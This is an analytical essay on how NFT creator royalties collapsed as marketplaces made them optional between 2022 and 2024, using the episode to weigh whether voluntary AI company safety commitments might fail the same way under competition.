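# The collapse of NFT creator royalties and what it shows about voluntary AI safety commitments

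## How NFT royalties worked and what AI companies have promised

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. The entry shows who owns a particular item, most often a digital picture, and the owner can sell it. For a few years, an NFT's creator also received a small percentage of the price each time an owner resold it, a payment called the creator royalty. No law required the royalty. Creators received it because the dominant marketplaces, above all OpenSea, took it out of each sale and passed it on. Between 2022 and 2024, rival marketplaces made the royalty optional, the large ones followed, and royalty income dwindled.

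AI companies have publicly promised safety measures that no law requires, and many people predict that these promises will collapse as NFT royalties did. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how the royalties worked, and in particular on who could refuse to honor them.

### One resale, step by step

Two programs take part in an NFT sale. Both are smart contracts: programs that sit on a blockchain and run as written when someone calls them. The token contract keeps the list of owners for a collection, meaning a family of related NFTs. The marketplace contract handles trades. Das, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem*, set out how the two interact on eight marketplaces that use the Ethereum blockchain. Royalties apply only to resales, the sales that later owners make after the creator's own first sale. On OpenSea a resale goes roughly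 like this:

1. The owner approves the marketplace contract as an "operator", which gives it permission to move her NFTs. The NFT itself stays in her wallet, her account on the blockchain.
2. She signs a listing that states her price. OpenSea keeps the listing in its own database, which saves network fees.
3. A buyer accepts the price and sends the payment to the marketplace contract.
4. The marketplace contract checks the buyer's order against the signed listing, divides the money, and calls the token contract to change the owner. This all happens in one transaction, which either completes in full or fails, so neither party has to trust the other.

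The marketplace keeps its own fee, which was 2.5% at OpenSea. The creator gets the royalty, and the seller gets the rest of the money.

In practice, creators often had to wait for their royalties. *NFT Royalties*, an October 2022 report from the research arm of the crypto firm Galaxy Digital, describes OpenSea as paying out accumulated royalties usually every couple of weeks. OpenSea had by then moved to a new marketplace contract called Seaport. OpenSea's technical reference, *Interface*, says a Seaport sale can pay "additional recipients" immediately, but its June 2022 announcement, *Launching Seaport*, still listed real-time fees for multiple creators as a future feature. Creators therefore often relied on OpenSea both to deduct the royalty and to forward it.

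In an example from the newsletter Decentralised.co, a buyer paid about 80 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or roughly $140,000, for a picture from the Bored Ape Yacht Club, one of the best-known collections. OpenSea received about 2 ETH, which was 2.5% of the price and worth around $3,500 at the time. Yuga Labs, the company that created the Apes, received the same amount, although it was not a party to the trade. The seller kept about 76 ETH.

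The royalty came out of the seller's proceeds, and Galaxy compares it to an estate agent's commission. Traders did not always see it. OpenSea did not show royalty amounts at checkout until October 2021, according to Blockworks' *NFT Royalties Top $1.8 Billion*.

### Why the token could not collect the royalty itself

NFT royalties "were never actually enforced onchain", as the venture capital firm a16z crypto writes in *How NFT royalties work*. Many creators thought that the royalty was part of the NFT and that the blockchain would collect it wherever the NFT was resold. Huber and Schlosberg (2024) call this belief false in *SACRÉ BLEU* and describe the payments as a social contract that rested on "goodwill and mere ignorance of alternatives".

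Under ERC-721, the technical standard that most Ethereum NFTs follow, a token contract cannot take a 2.5% royalty on a sale because it doesn't receive the price. The standard defines a function called transferFrom, which moves an NFT to a new owner. Its three inputs are the current owner's address, the new owner's address and the token's number. When a marketplace contract settles a sale, it handles the payment and sends the token contract only the instruction to change the owner. A sale for 80 ETH therefore produces the same call as a gift or a transfer between two wallets belonging to the same person.

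A creator could have programmed a charge on every transfer, since ERC-721 lists a transfer fee among the things a token contract may add. But the charge would also fall on gifts and on owners moving NFTs between their own wallets. Galaxy's researchers point out that owners could also avoid royalties by wrapping, which means locking the NFT in another contract and trading a substitute token that carries no royalty. Some later token designs do enforce payment by restricting who may transfer the NFT, but the collections that dominated the boom did not use them.

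Creators instead got a way to announce their terms. A second standard, ERC-2981, dates from 2020 and adds one function, royaltyInfo, which takes a token's number and sale price and returns a payment address and a royalty amount. If the creator has set 10% and the price is 999 units, the amount is 99 or 100, depending on rounding. Marketplaces had not shared their royalty settings, so a rate that a creator set on one site was unknown on the next, and the standard solved that problem.

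ERC-2981 does not force a marketplace to request the royalty amount or to pay it. The standard states that payment "must be voluntary" because no one can know which transfers are sales, and that creators would receive nothing from resales on a marketplace that chose not to adopt it. It predicts that marketplaces will adopt it willingly to give artists continuing support, but nothing in the code ensured that they would.

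### The sums involved

The forecast seemed right at first. Galaxy counted more than $1.8 billion in royalties paid to creators of Ethereum collections by October 2022, adding up the creator fees in a commercial database of NFT sales. The total excludes other blockchains such as Solana. The average royalty rate on OpenSea doubled from 3% to 6% over the preceding year.

Newer collections charged higher royalties. The Bored Apes had started at 2.5% in 2021, and several successful collections later that year asked for 5%. Goblintown, which its creators first gave away for free in 2022, charged 7.5%. NFT Worlds charged 9.5% and earned its team $15 million, even though its virtual land had lost 94% of its peak price. With OpenSea's own fee, a seller could lose up to 12.5% of the price, so a cheaper marketplace could save sellers a significant amount.

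The Bored Apes show why royalties appealed to creators. Yuga Labs took in $2.2 million when it first sold the collection and about $54 million in royalties afterwards, nearly 25 times as much. Few others did nearly as well. Ten entities earned 27% of all royalties, and 482 collections earned 80%. (Blockworks, reporting the same study, printed 428, which appears to be Galaxy's 482 with two digits swapped.) The law firm DLA Piper's *NFTs and secondary royalties* (2022) repeats Galaxy's totals for three companies: $147.6 million for Yuga Labs, $82.0 million for Art Blocks and $52.1 million for Chiru Labs, which made the Azuki collection. Together they earned about 16% of all royalties. Salmaan Qadir, one of the Galaxy researchers, said that "not many people are making tons of money from royalties", as quoted in CoinDesk's *NFT Royalties May Be ‘Dwindling,’ Galaxy Digital Researcher Says* (2022).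 Most of the money went to a small group of successful collections, some of them run by sizeable companies, although royalties had a reputation for supporting struggling artists.

Galaxy's report describes royalties as "socially enforced by norms", with marketplaces choosing to collect the money for creators in a way "similar to tipping". The comparison fits the marketplaces, which could choose whether to collect royalties, but not the sellers. Someone who sold a Bored Ape on OpenSea in 2021 had to pay, because OpenSea deducted the royalty from every sale of that collection. Qadir's phrase to CoinDesk, "social norms enforced by marketplaces", is closer. Because a handful of companies followed the norm and imposed it on a very large number of traders, a few changes of company policy could end royalties without any broad change in collectors' attitudes.

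### One marketplace with most of the trade

How few companies mattered can be measured. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, calculated the Shannon entropy of NFT trading, a measure of how evenly a total is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one marketplace's share of a day's trading volume, and the sum runs over all marketplaces. If one marketplace has all the trade, H is 0. Two marketplaces with half each give 1 bit, and four equal ones give 2 bits. Before 2022, H averaged 0.29 bits. Two marketplaces with 95% and 5% of the trade, for example, would produce about that number: 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29. Ju and colleagues treat anything below 1 as essentially a monopoly, and for most of the period the monopolist was OpenSea.

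Das and colleagues list 2021 trading volumes for eight Ethereum marketplaces, and OpenSea's $4.32 billion is only about 54% of the total. Most of the rest belongs to Axie and CryptoPunks, whose marketplaces exist to trade their own items. Without those two, OpenSea's share is about 85%. Galaxy still put it above 80% in October 2022. OpenSea was therefore almost the whole market for a creator selling a new collection to the general public.

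Ju and colleagues suggest that trade gathered in one place because NFTs are hard to compare. Units of an ordinary cryptocurrency are interchangeable, so a trader can compare prices across sites in seconds and switch. Each NFT is different, which makes comparison slow, and people tend to stay where they have found things before. As long as buyers stayed on OpenSea, sellers who disliked the royalty had few good alternatives. The royalty depended heavily on buyers staying there, probably more than on goodwill toward artists.

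Even so, some people were already avoiding royalties, and Das and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A seller could sell an NFT on another marketplace where the creator had never set a royalty. Or a seller could list the NFT on a marketplace, then transfer it directly to the buyer and settle the payment privately, which also avoided the marketplace fee. To estimate how often the second happened, they searched the blockchain for cases in which one address sent a listed NFT to another and received a payment from it within 15 minutes before or after the transfer.

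| Marketplace | Suspected private sales |
|---|---|
| OpenSea | 56,920 |
| Rarible | 2,777 |
| CryptoPunks | 814 |
| SuperRare | 302 |
| Sorare | 56 |
| Foundation | 5 |
| Axie | 0 |

Das and colleagues consider these counts conservative because the method misses payments made off the blockchain or outside the 15-minute window. But I would not assume that every case is a dodged royalty.

The search found 814 cases among CryptoPunks, even though that collection never charged a royalty. The OpenSea figure amounts to about one case for every 215 NFTs in a sample of 12.2 million, too little evasion to threaten the royalty system.

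Some creators also raised their royalties after the first sale, which OpenSea allowed. Das and colleagues found 157,450 instances, across about 9% of collections, in which the royalty had gone up since the previous sale. A buyer who checked the rate before paying could still owe more on resale.

### Voluntary safety commitments

A voluntary safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about testing, safeguards or pausing that no law requires it to keep. A company might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to stop training if its protections fall behind. Some of these promises are unilateral commitments, which apply whatever the company's rivals do. Others contain a matching clause, which lets the company lower its standard when a rival's is lower. Keeping a promise can take money and time that a competitor saves by never making it or by dropping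 it. OpenSea was in a similar position because collecting royalties made every sale on its site more expensive than the same sale on a site that did not collect them. The prediction that AI commitments will fail in the same way rests on the general claim that a norm upheld by a dominant firm fails once rivals can profit by ignoring it. That claim applies to AI only if rivals actually gain customers or time by promising less, and a leading company gives way when they do.

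## How marketplaces stopped collecting royalties, 2022 to 2024

The first marketplace known to have weakened royalties, X2Y2, was so small that few people noticed. It traded Ethereum NFTs and rewarded users with its own cryptocurrency. According to a chronology by the crypto news outlet The Block (2022), X2Y2 first experimented with lower payments to artists on 4 February 2022. It handled $11.1 million of trades that month and $9.46 million in March, compared with The Block's figures of $3.59 billion and $2.49 billion for the established market.

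The open dispute began on 8 July, when sudoswap launched a marketplace that paid creators nothing and charged only 0.5%. People deposited NFTs or ether into pools, and a formula set the price at which anyone could immediately buy from a pool or sell to it. This suited the cheapest items in a collection, which traders treat as more or less interchangeable. Blockworks reported that sudoswap justified the missing royalty by comparing its 0.5% fee with a usual 7.5% elsewhere (a 2.5% marketplace fee plus a 5% royalty) and saying that buyers often needed a 10% price rise just to break even.

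Sudoswap reached $50 million in total trading within two months, still small compared with OpenSea's. But that April OpenSea had bought Gem, which ran a site that searched several marketplaces for the lowest price. When Gem added sudoswap to its search, many people in the NFT business took the listing as a kind of endorsement from OpenSea, according to Galaxy.

X2Y2 went further in late August and let buyers set the royalty. Yet it also said that a 0% royalty would be bad for the industry if it became standard, and promised to work with others "to ensure it doesn't become the norm", as quoted in Forkast's *NFT marketplaces ditching standard royalty fees labeled “short-sighted”*. By October X2Y2 was the second-largest marketplace on Ethereum. OpenSea's 30-day sales were more than $320 million, almost 4.5 times X2Y2's, which puts X2Y2's at a little over $70 million.

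The NFT market was shrinking at the time. Forkast puts sales at $4.7 billion in January 2022 and $700 million in August. Marketplaces dropped royalties on the premise that collecting them was bad business when trading and prices had fallen so far, according to Axios' *OpenSea plans to enforce NFT royalties on-chain, strong-arming debate* (2022).

### Magic Eden gives way on Solana

On Solana, a rival blockchain with lower transaction costs, Magic Eden handled about 90% of NFT trade. Around the time of X2Y2's August announcement, a small competitor called Yawww made royalties optional. Hadeswap opened later in the summer with pools like sudoswap's and no royalties. Solanart, like Yawww, let traders choose whether to pay them.

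Magic Eden at first sided with creators. On 13 September it declared its support for royalties and introduced MetaShield, a tool for marking NFTs whose sellers had avoided paying them (DLA Piper, 2022). Its market share then dropped from about 90% to as low as 60% within a few weeks.

Creators were also divided. DeGods was the most popular NFT collection on Solana, and its founder, who goes by Frank, argued on 13 August that royalties were "simply the best alignment of incentives between founders and holders (right now)". He warned that without them creators would charge more for the first sale and more projects would turn out to be scams. On 10 October DeGods cut its royalty to zero, but Galaxy reported later that month that Frank still thought royalties were the best way to align a project's team with its owners.

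On 15 October, Magic Eden made royalties optional and suspended its own 2% fee. "We hope that this decision is not permanent," the company wrote. A representative told users that "the market has already spoken", according to CoinDesk (2022). A few months later, Magic Eden's head of marketing, Tiffany Huang, said in The Defiant's *Solana Protocol Metaplex To Enable Royalty Enforcement* that the company had tried to "sandbag and really stand by the creator for as long as possible". But nobody used its tool, she said, and by October the competition was "having a really negative impact on our business".

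The decision worked commercially, since Magic Eden's share soon climbed back to around 90%. The recovery is fairly strong evidence that traders had left because of costs. But Magic Eden also removed its marketplace fee on the same day, so the recovery doesn't show how much the royalty alone mattered.

By then, Magic Eden had lost far more trade to royalty-free rivals than OpenSea had. Galaxy's researchers suggest that Solana attracted more people who bought NFTs to resell quickly, while Ethereum had more wealthy collectors who kept expensive pieces and cared less about a fee when they sold. The artist Tyler Hobbs, whose Fidenza series is among the most valuable on Ethereum, made a similar argument and predicted that creators there would "put up much more of a fight". They did, but OpenSea held out only a few months longer than Magic Eden.

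### OpenSea resists, then follows Blur

Blur, a marketplace aimed at professional traders, opened in October 2022. It charged no marketplace fee, did not require royalties, and promised its users free tokens (an airdrop). After creators criticized it, Blur soon let collections choose whether to enforce royalties, according to CoinDesk's *NFT Creator Royalty Payments Hit Two-Year Low* (2023). LooksRare, an Ethereum marketplace that had opened in January, stopped collecting royalties on 27 October and paid creators 0.5% out of its own trading fee instead.

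This left OpenSea, still by far the largest marketplace, as the main one collecting royalties in full. On the weekend of 5 and 6 November, its chief executive, Devin Finzer, announced that OpenSea would enforce royalties for new collections that adopted a blocklist of marketplaces that did not pay them. The blocklist soon became known as the Operator Filter. OpenSea gave itself about a month to decide what to do about existing collections, and was considering making their royalties optional. Finzer called it "the bitter pill" that most of these collections had token contracts nobody could alter, so they could not adopt the blocklist without moving to a new contract.

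Creators protested, and on 9 November OpenSea promised to keep collecting royalties on all existing collections. Beyer (2022), in *We Need to Talk About OpenSea and Creator Royalties*, treated the promise as a major victory for NFT creators and collectors. But in the series of posts announcing the promise, OpenSea warned that NFTs were "trending toward significantly fewer fees paid to creators". Later that month OpenSea (2022) reported that creators had earned $1.1 billion from royalties on its site since January, and said it was "committed to helping to protect creator fees".

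In January 2023 Blur used OpenSea's Seaport contract to get around the blocklist, and set a minimum royalty of 0.5%. In mid-February it published a post telling creators to block OpenSea. By then OpenSea's rules prevented a collection from earning full royalties on both sites.

OpenSea gave in on 17 February, 100 days after its promise about existing collections. It made three changes, set out in CoinDesk's *OpenSea Goes Zero-Fee, Creator Royalties Optional* (2023):

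- It cut its own 2.5% fee to zero for a limited time.
- It made royalties optional, above a minimum of 0.5%, for every collection without on-chain enforcement.
- It stopped its blocklist from excluding marketplaces with the same policy.

*OpenSea Just Cut Fees and Creator Royalties* (Thomas, 2023) reports that the second change covered almost every collection created before 2023. The 0.5% minimum royalty matched Blur's.

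OpenSea said that users and trading had been moving since October to marketplaces that did not fully enforce royalties, and that 80% of trading volume was now on sites without fees. It said Blur's latest actions "prove that our attempts are not working". OpenSea had kept most of its users. According to Fortune, it had 317,000 traders in February, more than three times as many as Blur. But Blur had taken the people who traded most, and they accounted for most of the trading volume.

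The few collections that had adopted the blocklist kept full royalties on OpenSea for another year. In August 2023, OpenSea (2023) announced that it would switch off the blocklist on 31 August and make royalties optional for new collections from the same day. It would keep enforcing royalties through 29 February 2024 for collections already using the blocklist and for existing collections on blockchains other than Ethereum. After that date, traders could decide whether to pay royalties on any collection. According to *For artists to earn better compensation from NFTs* (Barrett, 2023), OpenSea was the last major marketplace to give up mandatory royalties.

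OpenSea gave several reasons for ending enforcement. It said the blocklist needed every marketplace's support, and Blur, LooksRare and others had got round it. It also said buyers expected full control of what they owned, and restrictions on where they could sell interfered with that. It described royalties as "just one of many revenue streams" open to creators, nine months after calling them "revolutionary", and wrote that it was ending only the "ineffective, unilateral enforcement" of creator fees. The first reason is the strongest because the trading figures support it. OpenSea could equally have made the ownership argument in November 2022, when it promised to keep enforcing the fees.

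### What traders paid when they could choose

The marketplace X2Y2 was an early test of voluntary payment. The share of its buyers who chose to pay the royalty fell from about 75% in late September 2022 to about 18% by 28 October, according to figures posted by the research director of the NFT collective Proof and reported by Futurism (2022). He predicted that leaving payment to the buyer would "prove to just be a 0-royalty policy over time", because "free riding is too easy".

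Such a large drop in a month could have happened without the same buyers changing their behavior. X2Y2 was attracting new customers, and people who move to a marketplace with optional royalties are presumably less inclined to pay them. Some of the trades were also fake. X2Y2 handed out tokens in proportion to trading, so people could earn tokens by trading an NFT back and forth between their own accounts, a practice called wash trading. They had no reason to pay an optional royalty on those trades. However, *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies only 20.6% of X2Y2's transactions as wash trades, although those trades made up 84.2% of its volume. That share of transactions could explain only part of an 82% refusal rate among buyers.

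OpenSea published figures for the whole market when it made its November promise. On 12 October the 20 largest collections were receiving 77% of the royalties they had set, and four weeks later 56% (CoinDesk, 2022). OpenSea was still collecting royalties in full, so the shortfall came from trades on other sites. *Leading NFT Marketplace OpenSea Explains Why They Are Continuing To Enforce Creator Fees* (Dolor, 2022) reports that the shortfall was well over $1 million in a single week.

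Once OpenSea and Blur both had a 0.5% minimum, few traders paid more than that. The best figures come from Highlight's *Blockchain Royalties*, an analysis from early 2024. Highlight runs an NFT platform and was about to open a marketplace that would encourage people to pay royalties, so it had an interest in finding that collectors were willing to pay them. Even so, it found that royalties averaged about 0.8% of the value of all trades. On Blur they averaged around 0.4%, below the 0.5% minimum, because Blur still allowed zero for collections that had not registered a royalty on every marketplace.

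OpenSea's rate was about 2%, but that included collections for which it still enforced payment. When Highlight roughly filtered these out by excluding every collection that received more than 5%, OpenSea's rate fell to 0.75%. OpenSea filled in the creator's preferred rate by default, and most sellers evidently lowered it.

Art collectors paid royalties at higher rates than people trading profile pictures, the large sets of cartoon portraits that owners use as avatars. Royalties on well-known profile-picture collections such as Azuki and the Bored Apes had fallen from between 2.5% and 5% to less than 0.5%, and in some weeks Azuki received less than 0.1%. A handful of art projects that Highlight sampled still received 1.5% to 2.5%. The artist Matt Kane said that some of his collectors sent him the royalty themselves after buying on a site that did not collect it (Shukla, 2023, *NFT exchanges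 knocked for slashing artist royalty rates amid painful slump*). Some buyers did pay out of goodwill toward artists, but even where that goodwill was strongest it brought in perhaps a third of the old royalty, and most NFT trading was not in art of that kind.

### Falling rates and falling trade

Royalty income fell much further than the royalty rate because trading collapsed too. The most quoted figures come from Nansen, a firm that analyzes blockchain data. Monthly royalties fell from a peak of $269 million in January 2022 to $4.3 million in July 2023, while the rate fell from "as much as 5%" to 0.6%, according to Shukla. The same article gives total trading for January 2022 as $17 billion, which does not fit the other figures because $269 million is only 1.6% of $17 billion.

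Wash trading almost certainly accounts for most of the gap. The $17 billion comes from another data firm, Token Terminal, whereas Nansen excludes suspected wash trades from its volume figures. LooksRare opened that January and rewarded traders with tokens according to how much they traded. Reuters' *Unreal demand?* reports that it recorded at least $10.8 billion of trades in roughly its first month, and Niu and colleagues find that wash trades made up as much as 98.2% of its January volume. Removing those trades from the $17 billion leaves about $6.4 billion, which gives a royalty rate of 4.2%. OpenSea alone handled roughly $5 billion that month, according to Fortune (2022), and the $269 million in royalties is 5.4% of that.

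The wash trades also added almost nothing to royalties, because the traders seem to have picked collections that did not charge any. *NFTDisk* (2023), a paper on a tool for spotting wash trades visually, includes a case study in which an NFT product manager found heavy wash trading in the Meebits and Loot collections in January 2022 and very little in Azuki and the Bored Apes. Meebits charged no royalty until Yuga Labs set one of 5%. This was one user looking at four collections, but the traders had an obvious motive to avoid royalties, since paying 5% on every fake sale would have used up their reward. A rate of around 5% therefore describes genuine trading in January 2022 much better than 1.6% does.

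The July 2023 figure is also consistent with reported trading volumes. Shukla says trading had fallen 95% from $17 billion, which leaves about $850 million, and Barrett cites $600 million from the data firm DappRadar. Royalties of $4.3 million are 0.5% of the first amount and 0.7% of the second, both close to Nansen's 0.6%.

Nansen's (2023) own figures are also inconsistent. The report gives an average royalty rate of 2.5% for 2022, but its totals imply a higher one. It counts 699,816 ETH of royalties up to 20 July 2023, of which 64.1% fell in 2022 and 9.4% in 2023. Its volume figures imply about 8.9 million ETH of trading in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2023. Dividing royalties by volume gives roughly 5.0% for 2022 and 1.5% for the first part of 2023. The royalty rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or so. The size of the fall is much more certain, at 76% by Nansen's stated averages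 and 71% by its totals.

These sources make it possible to separate the fall in trading from the fall in the rate. Royalties equal trading volume times the rate, so the two declines multiply:

| Period and source | Royalties shrank | Trading shrank | Rate shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to July 2023, in dollars (Nansen's figures in Shukla) | 63-fold | 7.5-fold | 8.3-fold |
| January 2022 to December 2023, in ether (Highlight) | 28-fold | 5.0-fold | 5.5-fold |
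| 2022 average to January–July 2023 average, in ether (Nansen) | 3.7-fold | 1.1-fold | 3.4-fold |

In the first row, the fall in trading is the fall in royalties divided by the fall in the royalty rate. It also includes a drop of about a third in the dollar price of ether.

The fall in trading and the fall in the royalty rate contributed about equally to the loss of royalty income since the peak, but the lower rate explains almost all of the loss relative to the average month of 2022. Trading crashed in the first eight months of 2022, while OpenSea and Magic Eden were still collecting royalties in full. The rate collapsed from October 2022 onward, when trading measured in ether had more or less stabilized. Royalty income would have been far lower in 2023 than at the peak whatever the marketplaces did, but their decisions removed most of what was left.

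Highlight attributes the drop in total royalty payments more to the shrinking market than to the lower rate, which is fair in absolute terms. Creators received 91,982 ETH in January 2022 and 3,339 ETH in December 2023. At a 5% rate, they would have received about 18,400 ETH in December 2023. The shrinking market therefore accounts for about 73,500 ETH of the monthly decline, and the lower rate for another 15,100 ETH. But the lower rate left creators with 82% less than they would have received at 5%, and that percentage is more useful for judging the effect of optional royalties.

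Blur, which had 66.4% of trading volume in the first part of 2023, gave its traders points that would count toward later token giveaways. Nansen thinks a large part of NFT trading may have been only for these points. If so, genuine trading fell more than the table shows, and the average royalty rate dropped partly because traders seeking points, who had good reason to keep costs down, replaced collectors who might have paid royalties.

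### Royalty rules after the collapse

In June 2023 sudoswap, the marketplace that had started the open dispute, reversed its position and released a second version that supports royalties on-chain. The new version reads the creator's rate through the ERC-2981 standard and a shared registry, according to Bankless' *The NFT Royalties Landscape* (2023). Creators can also accept a lower royalty in return for part of the trading fees from sudoswap's pools. By then sudoswap was a minor marketplace again, and the change put no visible pressure on the leading marketplaces.

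Several sites that specialize in art never stopped collecting royalties. Bankless's list of platforms that fully honored royalties in August 2023 includes Art Blocks, Foundation, SuperRare and Zora. Their customers were largely the collectors who, according to Highlight's evidence, were willing to pay more than they had to.

Magic Eden resumed enforcing royalties on some collections. It welcomed a new Solana token design in early 2023 that let creators ban marketplaces that did not pay royalties, and it later agreed with Yuga Labs to honor royalties on Ethereum. Chris Akhavan, a Magic Eden executive, told Shukla that rules had to work through code, "not through hoping social norms will be enough".

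At the start of 2024, Blur enforced a minimum royalty of 0.5% for collections that had registered a royalty on all the main marketplaces. It paid the full royalty only to collections that had tried to block it, because its way around the blocklist required it to, and it enforced nothing for the rest. After 29 February 2024, OpenSea made royalties optional for all collections and set no date for a return to mandatory payment. Marketplaces had revised their terms every few months since 2022, so the rules of early 2024 are only a rough guide to what sellers on these sites pay in 2026.

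## Why one cheaper marketplace could undo the norm

Sudoswap and X2Y2 had only a small share of genuine NFT trade when they stopped requiring royalties, yet much larger companies followed them within months. Frequent traders paid the most in royalties and could easily switch marketplaces. As they began to leave, a marketplace that kept collecting royalties lost business and helped creators less and less, because the same NFTs were being sold elsewhere.

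### What the seller keeps

Someone who sells an NFT at price P keeps

P(1 − f − r)

where f is the marketplace fee and r is the creator royalty, both as fractions of the price. To get back what she paid, she has to sell for 1/(1 − f − r) times her purchase price. With a 2.5% marketplace fee and a 5% royalty, that is 1/0.925, so the price must rise by 8.1%. With sudoswap's 0.5% fee and no royalty, it must rise by only 0.5%.

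Some collections charged much more than 5%. At a town hall Magic Eden held after making royalties optional, one participant blamed royalties of 10% to 12%, and thought that marketplaces without royalties would not have caught on if Magic Eden had capped the rate. With a 12% royalty and Magic Eden's 2% fee, a reseller needed a 16.3% price increase to break even.

A collector who sells after five years can cover the 8.1% if the price grows 1.6% a year. Someone who resells within a week needs the price to rise the full 8.1% in that week, and pays the charges again on the next sale. A trader who resells ten times with the same money, at unchanged prices, has 46% of it left at the higher charges and 95% at the lower ones. Frequent traders had by far the strongest reason to leave, so Blur could take most of the trading volume even though most users stayed on OpenSea.

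Buyers had a reason to follow the sellers. A seller who lists at 10 ETH and pays 7.5% in charges receives 9.25 ETH. If the charges are 0.5%, she receives about the same amount at a price of 9.30 ETH. Any price between 9.30 and 10 ETH leaves both her and the buyer better off. Buyers who want the lowest price go to the cheaper site, which gives sellers another reason to list there.

This mutual attraction normally protects a dominant marketplace, since a new site without listings has nothing to offer buyers. But an NFT stays in its owner's wallet while it is for sale, so the owner can list it on several sites at once. Blur also began as an aggregator, a site where people could buy from other marketplaces' listings, which let it attract buyers before it had enough sellers of its own. By February 2023, according to Decentralised.co, OpenSea listings filled only about 16% of orders on Blur.

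Trade spread across more marketplaces accordingly. The entropy measure that Ju and colleagues use averaged 0.29 bits before 2022, rose above 1 after Blur opened a test version in May 2022, and peaked at 2.35. They describe the peak as a time when OpenSea and Blur competed roughly equally. But two equal marketplaces would give only 1 bit, and 2.35 bits requires at least six marketplaces, so several smaller entrants must also have had substantial recorded volumes. Some of this trade was fake. Niu and colleagues classify 94.5% of LooksRare's volume as wash trading.

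### Whether it was a prisoner's dilemma

Zhuoxun Yin, Magic Eden's co-founder and chief operating officer, told The Block in October 2022 that his company had faced "a classic prisoner's dilemma situation". In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two similar marketplaces, A and B, share a monthly profit of 100. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists A's profit first.

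| | B collects royalties | B makes them optional |
|---|---|---|
| **A collects royalties** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A makes them optional** | 80, 20 | x, x |

If B collects royalties, A earns 80 instead of 50 by making them optional. If B has already made them optional, A earns x instead of 20 by doing the same. As long as x is more than 20, both marketplaces will make royalties optional.

Whether they regret it depends on x. If x is 50, the marketplaces are back where they started, and the only difference is that traders keep money that used to go to creators. If cheaper trading leads to more of it, x could be above 50, and both marketplaces gain. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if x is between 20 and 50. (Below 20, a marketplace would do better to go on collecting after its rival had stopped.)

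If x is below 50, the most likely reason is that creators leave or stop making NFTs, so there is less to trade. Metaplex, the company behind Solana's main NFT standard, warned in documents quoted by The Block that trades without royalties create "a structural risk to the NFT economy at-large". Betty, in *Greed killed NFT royalties. The marketplaces that dropped them could be next*, predicted that trade would split among specialized marketplaces that respected creators' terms. Betty co-founded the NFT collection Deadfellaz and so had an obvious interest in royalties.

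One very large creator, Yuga Labs, did leave OpenSea. It announced the break in August 2023 and then arranged for Magic Eden to open an Ethereum marketplace contractually required to honor royalties, according to The Block (2023). Yuga had earned more royalties than any other company, so its departure hurt OpenSea. But few creators were important enough to make a marketplace change its policy by leaving.

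Marketplaces also lost income from their own fees. Magic Eden and OpenSea both suspended these fees when they made royalties optional, and in May 2023 Magic Eden started paying people to trade. Fortune (2023) reported that a seller who listed a Solana NFT for 100 SOL (Solana's currency) received 100.25 SOL. These losses came from a price war over marketplace fees, which could have happened with royalties still in place. Marketplaces could also have dropped royalties and kept their fees, and Betty says most did.

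So Yin's description fits the fee war better than it fits the end of royalties. Marketplaces would have been better off if they had all kept their fees. But creators, who were not players in the game, bore most of the loss from optional royalties, and traders got the benefit, so marketplaces had little reason of their own to bring royalties back. Creators could also compete by charging less, as DeGods and its sister collection y00ts did, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Whatever happened to NFT creator royalties?* (2022).

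Magic Eden feared being the only marketplace to collect royalties, the outcome worth 20 in the table. ChartFu, who answered questions for Magic Eden at the town hall, said that 60,000 to 70,000 wallets were soon trading without royalties, and that refusing to adapt would have meant "the end of our business". After the change, the site kept full royalties as the default, so traders had to take an extra step to avoid paying them. Even so, The Block reported about a week later that trades without royalties already outnumbered trades with them.

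### Why the prospect of retaliation did not restrain newcomers

Marketplaces compete month after month, and repeated competition can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains when competing firms will all keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Collecting royalties is similar because each marketplace keeps the cost of trading high on the understanding that the others will too.

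Their basic model has n firms that sell the same product at the same cost. While all of them keep the price high, they earn a total profit of π in each period, and each gets π/n. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole π for one period. The others then cut their prices for good, and nobody earns anything after that. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to a firm today. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

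(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

The sum in the second bracket equals 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. Cooperation gets harder as the number of firms grows because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's.

These thresholds are easy to meet. A company that discounts future profits at 20% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.985, which is high enough to sustain cooperation among 66 firms. Marketplaces also couldn't cheat in secret, because they announced their royalty policies and the blockchain recorded the trades. Royalties should have survived if the model described NFT marketplaces accurately, but it is inaccurate in at least two ways.

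One is that the marketplaces did not keep the royalty. In the model, firms lose all their profit when cooperation ends, whereas a marketplace could go on earning fees. Let a be a marketplace's profit while everyone collects royalties, d its profit in the one period when it alone has stopped, and x its profit once everyone has stopped. The condition is then

δ ≥ (d − a)/(d − x)

With the table's figures of a = 50 and d = 80, δ must be at least 0.6 if x is 30 and at least 0.86 if x is 45. If x is 50, marketplaces lose nothing when royalties disappear everywhere, so they have no reason to fear that outcome. δ would then have to be 1, and no company values future profits that highly.

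The other problem is that the firms had unequal market shares. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with market share s prefers to keep the existing arrangement only if δ ≥ 1 − s. OpenSea, with 80% of the trade, needed a δ of only 0.2, while a marketplace with 5% would need 0.95 and a new one, with no share, would need 1. The incumbents could threaten to end the arrangement, but that would not deter a newcomer that earned nothing from it. The newcomer could have collected royalties like everyone else and hoped to grow, but then traders would have had less reason to try it.

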